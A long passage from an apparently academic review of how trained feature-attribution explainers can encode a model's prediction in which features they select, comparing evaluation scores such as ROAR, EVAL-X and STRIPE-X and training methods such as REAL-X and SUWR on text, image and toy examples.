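The same paper found signs of encoding in a selector that saw only the text. The researchers trained it on descriptions of how beers look and penalized it for keeping more than 20% of the words. It tended to keep color words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of the descriptions start with a color, so the researchers concluded that the selector was using some colors to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The kept words predicted the label with 76.4% accuracy on held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for the full text. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a beer's color may affect how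 people rate its appearance.

### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues found a much clearer case. They trained L2X on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and let it keep one of each image's 784 pixels. From that pixel, the approximator identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the explainer must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position, which has 784 possible values. L2X's explainer sees only the image, so it had to learn to recognize digits to do this. The target here was the true digit, but an explainer could encode a model's predictions in the same way.

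Jethani and colleagues also proved that training can favor such codes. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each kept feature, then the best solution never keeps more than one feature per input. If the input leaves some uncertainty about the class, different masks can stand for different probabilities. L2X keeps a fixed number of features instead of penalizing each one, which can make even more masks available for a code.

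L2X's earlier result with threes and eights is more trustworthy because it came from the original classifier. That classifier was not trained with the explainer, so it could not have learned to infer the prediction from the explainer's choice of features.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces the problem to replacing removed features with a fixed value, usually zero, which lets the approximator learn from which features are missing.

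### Two definitions

Encoding is easy to recognize when the explainer keeps a black background pixel, but other cases need a precise definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one. Let S be a set of features, x_S their values, and E(x) the set that the explainer keeps for input x. The explainer encodes if, for some sets S and values a that occur with more than zero probability,

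p(y | x_S = a, E(x) = S) ≠ p(y | x_S = a).

The right-hand side is the distribution of the output given only the values of the features in S. The left-hand side is also conditioned on the explainer having chosen S. For example, suppose half of all texts are negative and "The" is equally common as the first word in both classes. A text that starts with "The" has a 50% chance of being negative. If the explainer uses the first-word code and kept that word, the chance is 100%.

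Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only if the kept values leave some doubt about whether the explainer would choose this mask and the choice provides extra information about the output. An explainer that always keeps the same features never encodes, because its choice is never in doubt.

The definition also covers cases where the kept features look relevant. Consider four equally common reviews:

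- "My day was terrible, but the movie was good."
- "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great."
- "The movie was not great, but the day was not great."
- "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great."

"Terrible" is the fourth word in three of these reviews, two of which are negative about the movie. An explainer could infer from the whole second review that it is negative, and keep "terrible" because it sounds more negative than "not great", even though "terrible" describes the day in that review. If the explainer keeps "terrible" only in negative reviews, its choice raises the probability of "negative" from two thirds to one.

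Explainers can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant evidence, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more relevant. An explainer can keep only the scan or only the X-ray, and the approximator can infer from that choice whether the troponin level was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a penalty on kept features favors leaving such a feature out. In three simulated datasets where one feature always had this role, L2X kept it for only 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs.

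By this definition, even a correct explainer for the "refund" classifier encodes. Suppose it keeps "refund" whenever the word occurs and a sentiment word otherwise. On its own, a word like "lovely" implies only a 98% chance of "positive", because some reviews that contain it also contain "refund". But the explainer keeps "lovely" only when "refund" is absent, so its choice raises the chance to 100%. The explainer always keeps the deciding word, but it would have to keep every word of the review to show that the absence of "refund" also mattered.

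Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard with two conditions. Write x_R for the values of the removed features. An explainer has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, E(x) = S),

and no feature leakage if

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, E(x) = S).

The condition on labels is essentially the same as Puli and colleagues' definition. The condition on features also forbids the mask from revealing anything about the removed features, even if they don't affect the output. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "lovely", and the explainer keeps one or the other depending on whether the review mentions the weather. If the weather has nothing to do with the verdict, Puli and colleagues would not call this encoding, but Oosterhuis and colleagues would call it feature leakage.

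Their example of both kinds of leakage uses two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. The explainer keeps the first flip if both are 1, the second if they differ, and neither if both are 0. A reader can work out the sum and both flips from the mask and any kept value, although the explainer keeps only 0.75 flips on average.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that an explainer satisfies both conditions exactly when the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of those features. If an explainer must keep exactly one feature and every combination of feature values can occur, it has to choose that feature without looking at the input, so any choice that depends on the input leaks.

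If the explained model is deterministic, an output-aware explainer E(x, f(x)) is just a function of x, and Puli and colleagues' definition applies unchanged. They leave explainers that receive an observed label to future work. If the model is random, as in the earlier example where it picks "good plot" or "bad acting" at random, an explainer that always names the right phrase also reveals the verdict. Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, which also rules out dependence on the label, would count this as leakage, so a leak-free explanation of that model would have to be wrong in some runs.

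Oosterhuis and colleagues tested methods directly against their stricter standard, using a problem with ten yes-or-no features that can all affect the label. For each number of kept features, they estimated the highest accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, TabNet, REAL-X and one other method all exceeded this limit, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to prevent encoding. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with only two features. The test works only for toy problems because computing the limit requires complete knowledge of the data.

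### Retraining a model on masked inputs

For real data, researchers need a score they can estimate. The approximator's accuracy is no use, because an approximator that has learned the code will get a high score. Running the explained model on the selected features avoids this, but a model may behave differently on incomplete inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by wrapping a film-review classifier in a program that changes the classifier's answers when it detects missing words. One common score measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. For one set of explanations, the wrapper raised this score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's predictions for complete reviews.

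ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the features that an explainer selected, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much worse the predictions get. The retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. ROAR can detect the first-word code. Removing "it" from "I loved every minute of it" leaves "loved", so the new model still predicts well and the explanation gets a poor score.

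But the new model can also read the mask, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show. Let M be the mask, x′ the image after removal and C the class. The information that x′ carries about the class is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

ROAR should measure I(x′; C | M), the information the remaining pixels contribute. I(M; C) is the information the mask itself carries about C. The last term can offset I(M; C), but it is zero if the removed pixels are visibly blank, because x′ then shows the mask.

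This can make a good explanation look bad. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer selects the object, and ROAR removes it. The hole shows where the object was, so the new model still gets every answer right, and ROAR gives the explainer a poor score, as if it had missed the important pixels. Rong and colleagues reduce the problem by filling the holes with values that are harder to recognize as replacements.

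ROAR can also give an encoding explanation the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove this with three fair coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃. When x₃ is 1, the output y equals x₁ with probability 0.9. When x₃ is 0, y equals x₂ with probability 0.9. The explainer keeps x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second, and never keeps x₃, which plays the role of troponin here. After ROAR removes the kept flip, only x₃ and the irrelevant flip remain, and they carry no information about y. The retrained model can therefore do no better than chance, so ROAR gives the explanation the best possible score even though it conceals that y depends on x₃.

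Puli and colleagues reach the same result for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected features without leaving a gap, then training a new model on the rest. In the original FRESH (Jain and colleagues, 2020), the new model trains on the selected words instead. That version also fails on this example. The kept flip matches y 90% of the time, so a model trained on it does as well as one trained on all three.

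### Scoring with random masks

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains its evaluation model on inputs with features removed at random, each with probability one half. These masks are independent of the input and the output, so the model cannot learn a code from them. It estimates p(y | x_S), whereas an approximator trained with the explainer learns p(y | x_S, E(x) = S). Encoding is the difference between these two distributions. EVAL-X scores an explainer by the average of log p(y | x_S) over its selections, or by how accurately the evaluation model predicts y from them.

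With EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of INVASE, a similar method that can keep a different number of features for each input, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

These results depend on how well the evaluation model has learned p(y | x_S). Random masks keep about 392 of an image's 784 pixels, so the model has almost never been trained on a single pixel alone. The low score here is still plausible, because one pixel contains little information about the digit. But Puli and colleagues show that a poorly trained evaluation model can give a perfect score to an explainer that keeps only noise. If the model wrongly associates one noise feature with "positive" and another with "negative", the explainer can keep whichever one produces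 the right answer.

Even a perfectly trained evaluation model has a more basic limitation. Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score:

- **Weak detection:** no encoding explanation can get the best possible score.
- **Strong detection:** every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR and FRESH fail both standards. EVAL-X passes the weak one if it uses log-probabilities. An explanation then gets the best possible score only if the kept values predict y as well as the full input does, in which case the mask adds no further information about y.

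The coin-flip example shows why EVAL-X fails the strong standard. If x₁ is 1 and x₃ is unknown, y is 1 with probability 0.7. The encoding explainer keeps the flip that y matches 90% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3, or −0.44. An explainer that always keeps x₃ doesn't encode, but x₃ alone doesn't help predict y, so its score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. Always keeping x₁ would score −0.61. The encoding explainer therefore scores highest among explainers limited to one feature. An explainer allowed two features could keep x₃ and the relevant flip and score −0.33, the best possible. A tight limit on the number of features can make encoding the best option even under EVAL-X.

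The difference doesn't show up in accuracy, because the evaluation model is right 90% of the time whether it sees the encoding explainer's single flip or all three. Puli and colleagues confirmed in simulations that several encoding explanations can match the best possible EVAL-X accuracy. They also proved that an optimal explanation doesn't encode, but that proof is about log-probabilities. Hsia and colleagues could still report optimal EVAL-X scores for two simple encoding schemes because they used accuracy and a related ranking measure.

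### Penalizing the information in the mask

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ.

Here φ is the average of I(D_S; y | x_S), where D_S is 1 if the explainer chooses S and 0 otherwise. φ measures how much the choice of S reveals about y to someone who already knows the values in S, and it is zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. The estimate of φ comes from training another network to predict the explainer's choice from the kept values, once with y as an input and once without it. If knowing y improves the predictions, the choice contains information about y.

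The encoding explainer in the coin-flip example has a φ of 0.10. With α set to 20, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments, its score would be about −2.5. An explainer that doesn't encode always scores at least −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing any features. When two classes are equally common, −H(y) is −0.69, and any lower score is a sign of encoding.

The scores were tested on images made of four patches. The two left-hand patches are both blue or both red, and each right-hand patch shows a cat or a dog. The label depends on the upper animal if the left-hand patches are blue and on the lower animal if they are red. Higher scores are better in every column.

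| What the explainer keeps | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal that determines the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower color patch, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best reproduces the full image's prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
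| Only the animal that determines the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the ideal one. EVAL-X ranks the ideal explanation first, but ranks the same two encoding explanations above the other non-encoding one, which always keeps the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones.

Users would not always want that ranking. An explainer that always keeps the lower animal doesn't give away the prediction through its selection, but the picture it keeps is irrelevant for every blue image. One that keeps only the deciding animal leaves out the color but always shows a relevant picture. The "refund" classifier is a more extreme case. If all positive words count as one word and all negative words as another, the explainer that always names the deciding word has an EVAL-X score of −0.01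 and a φ of 0.048. With α at 20, its STRIPE-X score is −0.97, so it ranks below an explainer that always keeps the same uninformative word. STRIPE-X measures whether an explanation includes everything that informed the selection, which is different from whether it names the features the model used.

α is also hard to choose. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks them correctly. The required α depends on how much the explanation encodes, so a value that works for one explanation may be too small for another. A large α also magnifies errors in estimating φ. When α is 20, an error of 0.01 in φ changes the score by 0.2.

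### Words chosen by Llama 3

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to look for encoding in explanations that did not come from a specially trained explainer. They generated 10,000 short reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective describes the movie. They asked Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, to state the sentiment about the movie and then list the words that explained it.

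On the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections, the explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and a φ of 0.114. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69. For over 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the ending. For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow" and ended with "that is it", Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the ending instead reversed the adjectives, it listed "resplendent". A reader who sees only these words would not learn that the ending mattered.

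The prompt told Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at but to select as few as possible, which may have encouraged it to leave out the ending. The required format put the sentiment before the explanation, so Llama 3, like an output-aware explainer, had the prediction available when it chose the words. Puli and colleagues did not test the reverse order, so the experiment cannot show whether this increased the encoding.

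## Experiments that gave the explainer the predicted output

Two groups of researchers have each trained an explainer with and without the predicted output and published both sets of scores. The experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks that are very small by today's standards. In both, giving the explainer the output made the answer easier to predict from the words it kept. It also made the explanations much worse, unless an extra network penalized the explainer for leaving out informative words.

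### A classifier that explains itself

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the researchers trained a two-part text classifier, following a 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. A selector chooses some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The chosen words serve as the explanation, and there is no separate model being explained. Both parts train on true labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those labels rather than with a black box.

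The label-aware version adds an ordinary classifier, trained beforehand, that reads the whole text and predicts a label. The selector, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word, now starts from a vector representing that label. The researchers call this an introspective generator.

They also added a third player, a network that receives only the discarded words and tries to predict the label from them. Let L_p be the predictor's loss and L_c the third player's. The selector minimizes

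L_p + λ × max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

plus penalties for keeping too many words or too many separate fragments. The second term disappears once the third player's loss exceeds the predictor's by a margin h. Since each word is either kept or discarded, the selector learns by reinforcement learning, with accuracies replacing the two losses so that the rewards stay within bounds.

Suppose the selector uses the code from the previous section, keeping the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor is always right, so L_p is zero. But the third player receives the rest of the text, which includes words like "superb" and has a gap at the beginning or the end that also reveals the label. Its loss is therefore zero too, and the selector incurs the full penalty h. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to remove the words that reveal the label from the remaining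 text.

The researchers proved that a selection minimizes this objective if it is short, predicts the label as well as the full text does, and leaves behind words that are sufficiently uninformative. Some encoding selections meet these conditions. In the example with three coin flips, x₃ determines whether y follows x₁ or x₂, and the explainer keeps only the flip that y follows. A predictor that can see which flip was kept does as well as it would with all three, while the third player predicts no better than chance. The third player therefore adds no penalty for concealing x₃.

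### Beer reviews

The main test used beer reviews that discuss appearance, smell and taste. The task was to predict whether the reviewer rated the appearance highly. For 994 reviews, people marked the sentences about appearance, which contained about 18% of the words. Precision is the share of the words the selector kept that are in marked sentences, and recall is the share of the words in marked sentences that the selector kept. All figures are percentages.

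| What the selector sees | Third player? | Accuracy, 10% of words kept | Precision, 10% kept | Accuracy, 20% kept | Recall, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random words) | No | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| Text | No | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| Text and label | No | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Text | Yes | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Text and label | Yes | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

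Without the third player, the label raised accuracy by about five points when the selector kept 10% of the words, but precision fell by almost 18 points. With 20% of the words, recall fell by 20 points.

We can learn little about the kept words from the gain in accuracy. A classifier that reads the full text labels 87.59% of these reviews correctly. If the selector only passed such a classifier's label to the predictor, the predictor would reach the same accuracy, which is very close to the observed 87.10%.

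In a negative review from a related task, the reviewer complained about a cloudy beer with sediment that looked "pretty gross" and had no foam. Given only the text, the selector kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Given the label too, it kept a period, "looks" and "no" twice. With both the label and the third player, it kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

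The third player restored most of the lost precision. The researchers compared this full version with the original 2016 design and found much higher accuracy with a loss of only 0.47 points of precision, but the two designs differ in both the third player and the label. The last two rows of the table isolate the label's effect. With 10% of the words, adding the label raised accuracy by 2.71 points and lowered precision by 0.87 points. With 20%, it raised accuracy by 2.61 points but lowered recall by 5.76 points. The selector with the third player but without the label scored best on both measures of explanation quality.

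These measures are imperfect. Any word from a marked sentence counts as correct, even "the". A word about the smell counts as wrong, although a classifier could reasonably use it if beers that smell bad also get lower ratings for appearance. The researchers chose all settings by accuracy alone, which kept the annotations out of training but may have favored settings in which the selector successfully encoded the label.

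They also trained the text-only selector to predict the original numerical ratings. Its precision with 10% of the words was 90.1%, compared with 86.14% on the two-class task. This fits their view that numerical targets give a selector richer feedback, but they did not test the label-aware selector on the numerical task.

### What the discarded words still reveal

In a harder version of the task, the reviews contained only the sentences about appearance, so finding the right topic was no longer enough. The selectors kept an average of eight words. Another task was to classify the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence, such as cause and effect, into one of 19 classes. For this task, the selectors kept six words. Neither task had human annotations, so the researchers measured how accurately a network could predict the label from the discarded words (lower is better).

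| What the selector sees | Third player? | Beer: kept words | Beer: discarded words | Relations: kept words | Relations: discarded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random words) | No | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Text | No | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Text and label | No | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Text | Yes | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Text and label | Yes | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

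The third row is the paper's clearest evidence of encoding. With the label-aware selector's eight chosen words removed, a network still classified 85.8% of the beer reviews correctly, almost as many as from the full text (87.1%) and more than when random words were removed. Yet the predictor classified 87.0% correctly from the eight words alone. Either those words were less informative than random ones, or the gaps they left revealed the label. In both cases, the predictor was probably inferring the label from which words the selector chose.

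With the third player, the label added 2.4 points of accuracy on the beer reviews and left the discarded words about as informative as before. On the relation task, it improved both figures slightly. This is the only task in the paper where adding the label to the third player helped by every measure. However, the full version sometimes kept too many words on the relation task. For a sentence about someone who worked for a software company to pay off college loans, the words "software company" were enough to identify the relation, but the full version also kept "working for a" and "loans". The researchers suspected that such words happen to correlate with certain relations in the dataset.

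An appendix adds a fourth comparison, on finding related questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when relevant questions rank near the top of the results. With the third player, the selector scored 48.58 without the label and 48.55 with it. The discarded words scored 46.13 without the label and 48.37 with it, so the label did not help and left more information in the discarded words.

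The human study also cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the third player, because the full version has both and the 2016 design has neither. Two evaluators read beer reviews with the selected words blanked out, guessed the sentiment, and said whether they had enough evidence for their guess. They reported too little evidence for 54.0% of reviews when the full version had chosen the words and 43.5% when the 2016 design had, and their guesses were right less often (58.0% against 63.5%). Both differences favor the full version. The third player could account for the whole improvement, since in the automatic test the discarded words revealed slightly less with the third player alone than with the third player and the label together.

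### Adversarial Infidelity Learning

Liang and colleagues tested an output-aware explainer on separate black-box models. Their training method, Adversarial Infidelity Learning, uses the same idea as the third player. With x_S for the kept features and x_rest for the discarded ones, the explainer should maximize

I(x_S; y) − I(x_rest; y).

Liang and colleagues proved that the best selection for a given input and output maximizes the average of log p(y | x_S) − log p(y | x_rest). The first term is the L2X objective, which often has several equally good solutions on its own. If a review contains "superb" and "lovely", and either word is enough for the model to return "positive", an explainer can select one and ignore the other. The second term favors selecting both, because either word would still reveal the output if it were left in x_rest.

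Since neither probability is known, they train two approximators along with the explainer and alternate between two steps:

1. With the explainer fixed, one approximator learns to predict the model's output from the kept features, and the other learns to predict it from the discarded features.
2. With the approximators fixed, the explainer changes its selections so that the first approximator does better and the second does worse.

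For text, the second step takes a shortcut by training the explainer to make the second approximator predict the opposite verdict, rather than just increasing its error. This differs slightly from the stated objective, because words that always pointed to the opposite verdict would fully reveal the real one. The next round of training should partly correct for this, since the second approximator can learn to reverse such a signal.

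The output enters the explainer through a small three-layer network, which connects to the part of the explainer that summarizes the whole review. Training begins with a warm start, in which scores from a gradient-based method guide the explainer and then fade out. The warm start needs gradients, which a true black box does not provide, but it made almost no difference to the final scores.

### Removing the output

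In the ablation, Liang and colleagues removed one component at a time, using a film-review classifier with 88.60% accuracy. The explainer kept ten words per review. Four scores measure how often the classifier's original prediction can be recovered, two from the kept words and two from the discarded words. In each pair, one score comes from running the classifier itself and the other from training a new network on the masked reviews. A good explainer scores high on the kept words and low on the discarded words.

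| Version | Kept words, explained model | Kept words, new network | Discarded words, explained model | Discarded words, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.48 | 98.70 | 59.05 | 81.83 |
| Without the output | 92.47 | 91.99 | 54.28 | 79.82 |
| Without the adversary | 78.31 | 99.33 | 97.62 | 94.42 |
| Without the warm start | 98.38 | 98.97 | 60.22 | 81.07 |
| L2X, for comparison | 89.23 | 89.05 | 82.90 | 83.81 |

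Liang and colleagues conclude from these figures that the output is effective. The kept words support this, since they reproduced the verdict six points more often when the explainer had the output. But the discarded words also reproduced it more often, by nearly five points, which counts against the explainer because the objective rewards the difference between the two. Measured with the explained model, this difference was almost the same with the output (39.4 points) as without it (38.2). With newly trained networks, it was 16.9 points with the output and 12.2 without. Agreement is only a rough substitute for mutual information, but these differences suggest a smaller benefit than the kept words alone do.

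The explained model never trained with the explainer, so a code between them does not account for the improvement on kept words. But an explainer that knows the prediction has an easier way to raise this score. Suppose a long review contains 30 positive and 30 negative words, and the model narrowly classifies it as negative. An output-aware explainer can keep ten negative words, and the model will probably return "negative" again, whether or not those words decided the original classification. An input-only explainer first has to infer the model's classification. If it wrongly infers "positive" and keeps ten positive words, it fails the test. Seeing the output could therefore produce the whole six-point gain by preventing wrong guesses about close cases, without making the explainer any better at finding the words that influenced the prediction.

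People could be misled in the same way. Twenty employees of Tencent, where most of the researchers worked, used the selected words to guess the model's verdicts on 500 reviews. Their guesses matched the verdicts 92.98% of the time when the full method chose the words, compared with 84.97% for the best of the eight other methods. Ten words that all fit the verdict make it easy to guess, even if the model relied on other words. The employees did not rate the version of the method that wasn't given the model's output.

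### Removing the adversary

Without the adversary, a new network recovered the verdict from the kept words 99.33% of the time, but the explained model did so only 78.31% of the time. The new network trained on this explainer's masks, so it could learn a code that the explained model had never encountered. The explained model reproduced 97.62% of its verdicts from the discarded words, so the explainer had left out the useful ones. Some difference between the networks is normal because a model may handle mostly blank reviews badly, but the result from the discarded words rules that out as the main reason here.

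L2X is a useful baseline because it has neither the output nor the adversary, and Liang and colleagues used its explainer design for their own. Its two scores for kept words are almost identical, at 89.23% and 89.05%, so there is no sign of encoding. Adding only the output lowers the first to 78.31% and raises the second to 99.33%. Adding only the adversary raises both by about three points. The comparison is inexact because L2X's training also differs in other ways, but the pattern matches the beer review results. In both experiments, access to the output encouraged encoding, and it improved the explainer's scores without obvious damage only when another network checked the discarded words.

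The adversary's protection is limited. Liang and colleagues present a theorem that their training encourages the mask to be independent of the output. The second approximator sees the discarded words and the gaps between them, so the explainer is trained to reduce what these together reveal about the output. If they revealed nothing, neither would the mask, but the proof assumes that reducing this information leads to independence. In the experiment, a new network still recovered the verdict from the discarded words for 81.83% of reviews. If positive and negative verdicts are equally common, the discarded words and gaps must carry at least 0.32 bits of information about the verdict, out of a possible 1 bit. The theorem does not establish how much of that information is in the mask.

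Its strength also depends on the adversary's weight in training. When the two approximators have equal weights, a code that both can decode doesn't help the explainer, because the penalty from the adversary cancels the gain from the other approximator. For handwritten digits, Liang and colleagues set the adversary's weight to 0.001, so the penalty for using such a code would be almost zero.

One result on photographs of clothing suggests that some encoding of the prediction may have survived. The model distinguished two types of garment, and the explainer kept 64 of 784 pixels. A new network recovered the model's prediction from the discarded pixels 99.65% of the time, compared with 96.00% for L2X and 94.40% for VIBI. The adversary was meant to lower this figure. The positions of the gaps may have revealed the prediction, although a computationally intensive method that queries the model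 for each image scored even higher, at 100%.

Liang and colleagues ran the ablation only on the film reviews, so there is no evidence of what the output contributed on their three image datasets or their dataset of mobile-game players. They report averages over 20 runs, but not how much the runs varied. They also did not repeat the randomization test without the output, even though they had added the output partly to solve the sanity problem.

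### Later explainers

No later experiment on feature attribution for text, images or tables appears to have isolated the effect of showing the explainer the predicted output. Several designs include the output or leave it out without testing the alternative.

In *Learning to Explain: Generating Stable Explanations Fast*, Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate six existing attribution methods. They gave the explainer the predicted label by adding it to the beginning and end of each text, but did not train a version without it. On a dataset of film reviews, the top 30% of words according to Kernel SHAP reproduced the model's prediction 34% of the time, compared with 70% for the top 30% from the explainer trained to imitate it. The label may have helped the explainer discard words that did not fit the prediction. Training on thousands of noisy explanations could also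 have averaged out their errors, and this would happen even without the label. Either way, the result counts against Pan and colleagues' claim that an imitator can be no better than what it imitates.

An imitator would be a good test of whether seeing the predicted output helps an explainer, because it learns from fixed scores and has no approximator to which it could pass a code. If adding the label to its input reduced its error on new texts, encoding could not explain the improvement.

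In contrast, *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) gave its explainers only the text. The reference scores explained whichever class the classifier had ranked highest, so the explainers had to infer that class. They had a considerable advantage because they started as copies of the classifiers' own text-processing layers. This is close to the input-only explainer that contains a copy of f, and it is impossible with a black box. Even so, one explainer gave "tormented" a strongly negative score in a film review that the classifier had called positive, contrary to the reference scores. We can't tell whether the label would have prevented this. The two studies also used different models and measures, so comparing their results can't settle whether giving an explainer the label helps.

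Most newer explainers do not receive the output. The selector that Ellinson and colleagues introduced in 2026 receives only the input, as does the time-series explainer in *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026). Pan and colleagues train an explainer that also receives only the input and produces a set of scores for each class. An extra term in its training objective pushes the average scores to match the model's class probabilities, so the explainer must learn to predict the output. None of these papers reports what happens if the explainer receives the output directly.

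Two other designs use the output but do not show whether an explainer should see it. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calculates its scores from a language model's attention between the generated text and its sources, so it cannot work without the output. *Provenance Networks* (2025) describes a network with and without class information, but it attributes predictions to training examples instead of input features. Its class-aware mode is meant to match examples more precisely by searching only within the predicted class. This narrower search can help even if the network learns nothing more about why the model made its prediction.

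*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) compared networks that write an explanation as a sentence, with and without the predicted label in their input. The explanations improved substantially when the network received the predicted label instead of having to generate it. The published examples cover only cases where the predicted label was correct. Including the label in the input did not guarantee that the network used it. Without an additional training constraint, the network sometimes wrote the same explanation for two different labels.

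*LIREx* (2020) reports the opposite effect. Its explanation generator produced spurious explanations to fit the label it received, and produced fewer of them when the label was removed. The difference may arise because the generator had to justify labels that could be wrong for the text. Written explanations are also easier to invent than feature attributions, which can only point to parts of the input.

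## Training explainers whose selections cannot carry the prediction

A network that checks the discarded words penalizes encoding, but the explainer and the approximator can still learn a code. REAL-X, SUWR and Hide&Seek change the training or the selection procedure so that a code should be useless. In all three, the explainer receives only the input. Most of their experiments use true labels for training, and so test explanations of the data rather than of a black box.

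### Random masks for the approximator

Jethani and colleagues built REAL-X on the same idea as EVAL-X, their score based on random masks. Its approximator q learns to maximize the average of

log q(y | x_R),

where a coin flip for each feature decides whether it belongs to R. The explainer learns to maximize the average of

log q(y | x_S) − λ × |S|,

where S is its selection, |S| is the number of features in S, and λ is the penalty for each one. The approximator never learns from the explainer's selections. If the explainer starts keeping the first word of every negative text, it gains nothing, because word positions had no connection with the label in the approximator's training. The two networks can learn side by side, or the approximator can finish first. On three simulated datasets, this choice changed the EVAL-X scores by at most 0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

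As a control, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which trains its explainer in the same way but lets the approximator learn from the explainer's selections. On handwritten digits, BASE-X's approximator was 92.8% accurate from the selected pixels, but EVAL-X was only 56.9% accurate from the same pixels. For REAL-X, the figures were 93.8% and 86.7%. The comparison favors REAL-X because EVAL-X is trained exactly like REAL-X's approximator.

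A test with two radiologists avoids this problem. They ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. But the radiologists judged what would help a doctor, which may differ from what a network used.

Random masks do not prevent every kind of encoding. In the earlier example with three coin flips, x₃ determines whether y follows x₁ or x₂. Keeping x₃ and the flip that y follows gives REAL-X's explainer a score of −0.33 − 2λ. Keeping only the flip that y follows gives −0.44 − λ, which is the best score when λ is between about 0.12 and 0.25. Above that range, keeping nothing scores best. This fits the proof by Puli and colleagues that a tight limit on the number of features can make an encoding selection optimal under EVAL-X.

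The explainer has seen all three flips and shows the one most likely to match y, and the approximator isn't decoding anything. The same mechanism can explain how REAL-X, whose approximator cannot learn a code, still beat the highest accuracy possible without leakage in the test by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

Random masks also make the approximator's task harder, because it has to predict from any subset of the features. Jethani and colleagues compared a single network with 2,048 separate networks, one trained for each subset of 11 features, and found that the single network's scores were 0.001 to 0.027 lower. Ellinson and colleagues, who developed Hide&Seek, suggest that REAL-X predicts poorly because its approximator rarely trains on masks that keep only a few features. This explanation is convincing for images with hundreds of pixels, but less so for their own 11-feature datasets, because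 with 10,000 training examples each subset comes up about five times in every pass through the data.

### Uncovering features one step at a time

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", restricts what the explainer can see. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed it to meet their condition for avoiding leakage, which is that the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. It works as follows:

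1. All features start out hidden.
2. The explainer computes a probability of stopping from the values uncovered so far. If it stops, the uncovered features are the explanation, and the approximator predicts the label from them.
3. If it doesn't stop, it draws one or more new features from a distribution that also depends only on the uncovered values, and uncovers them.
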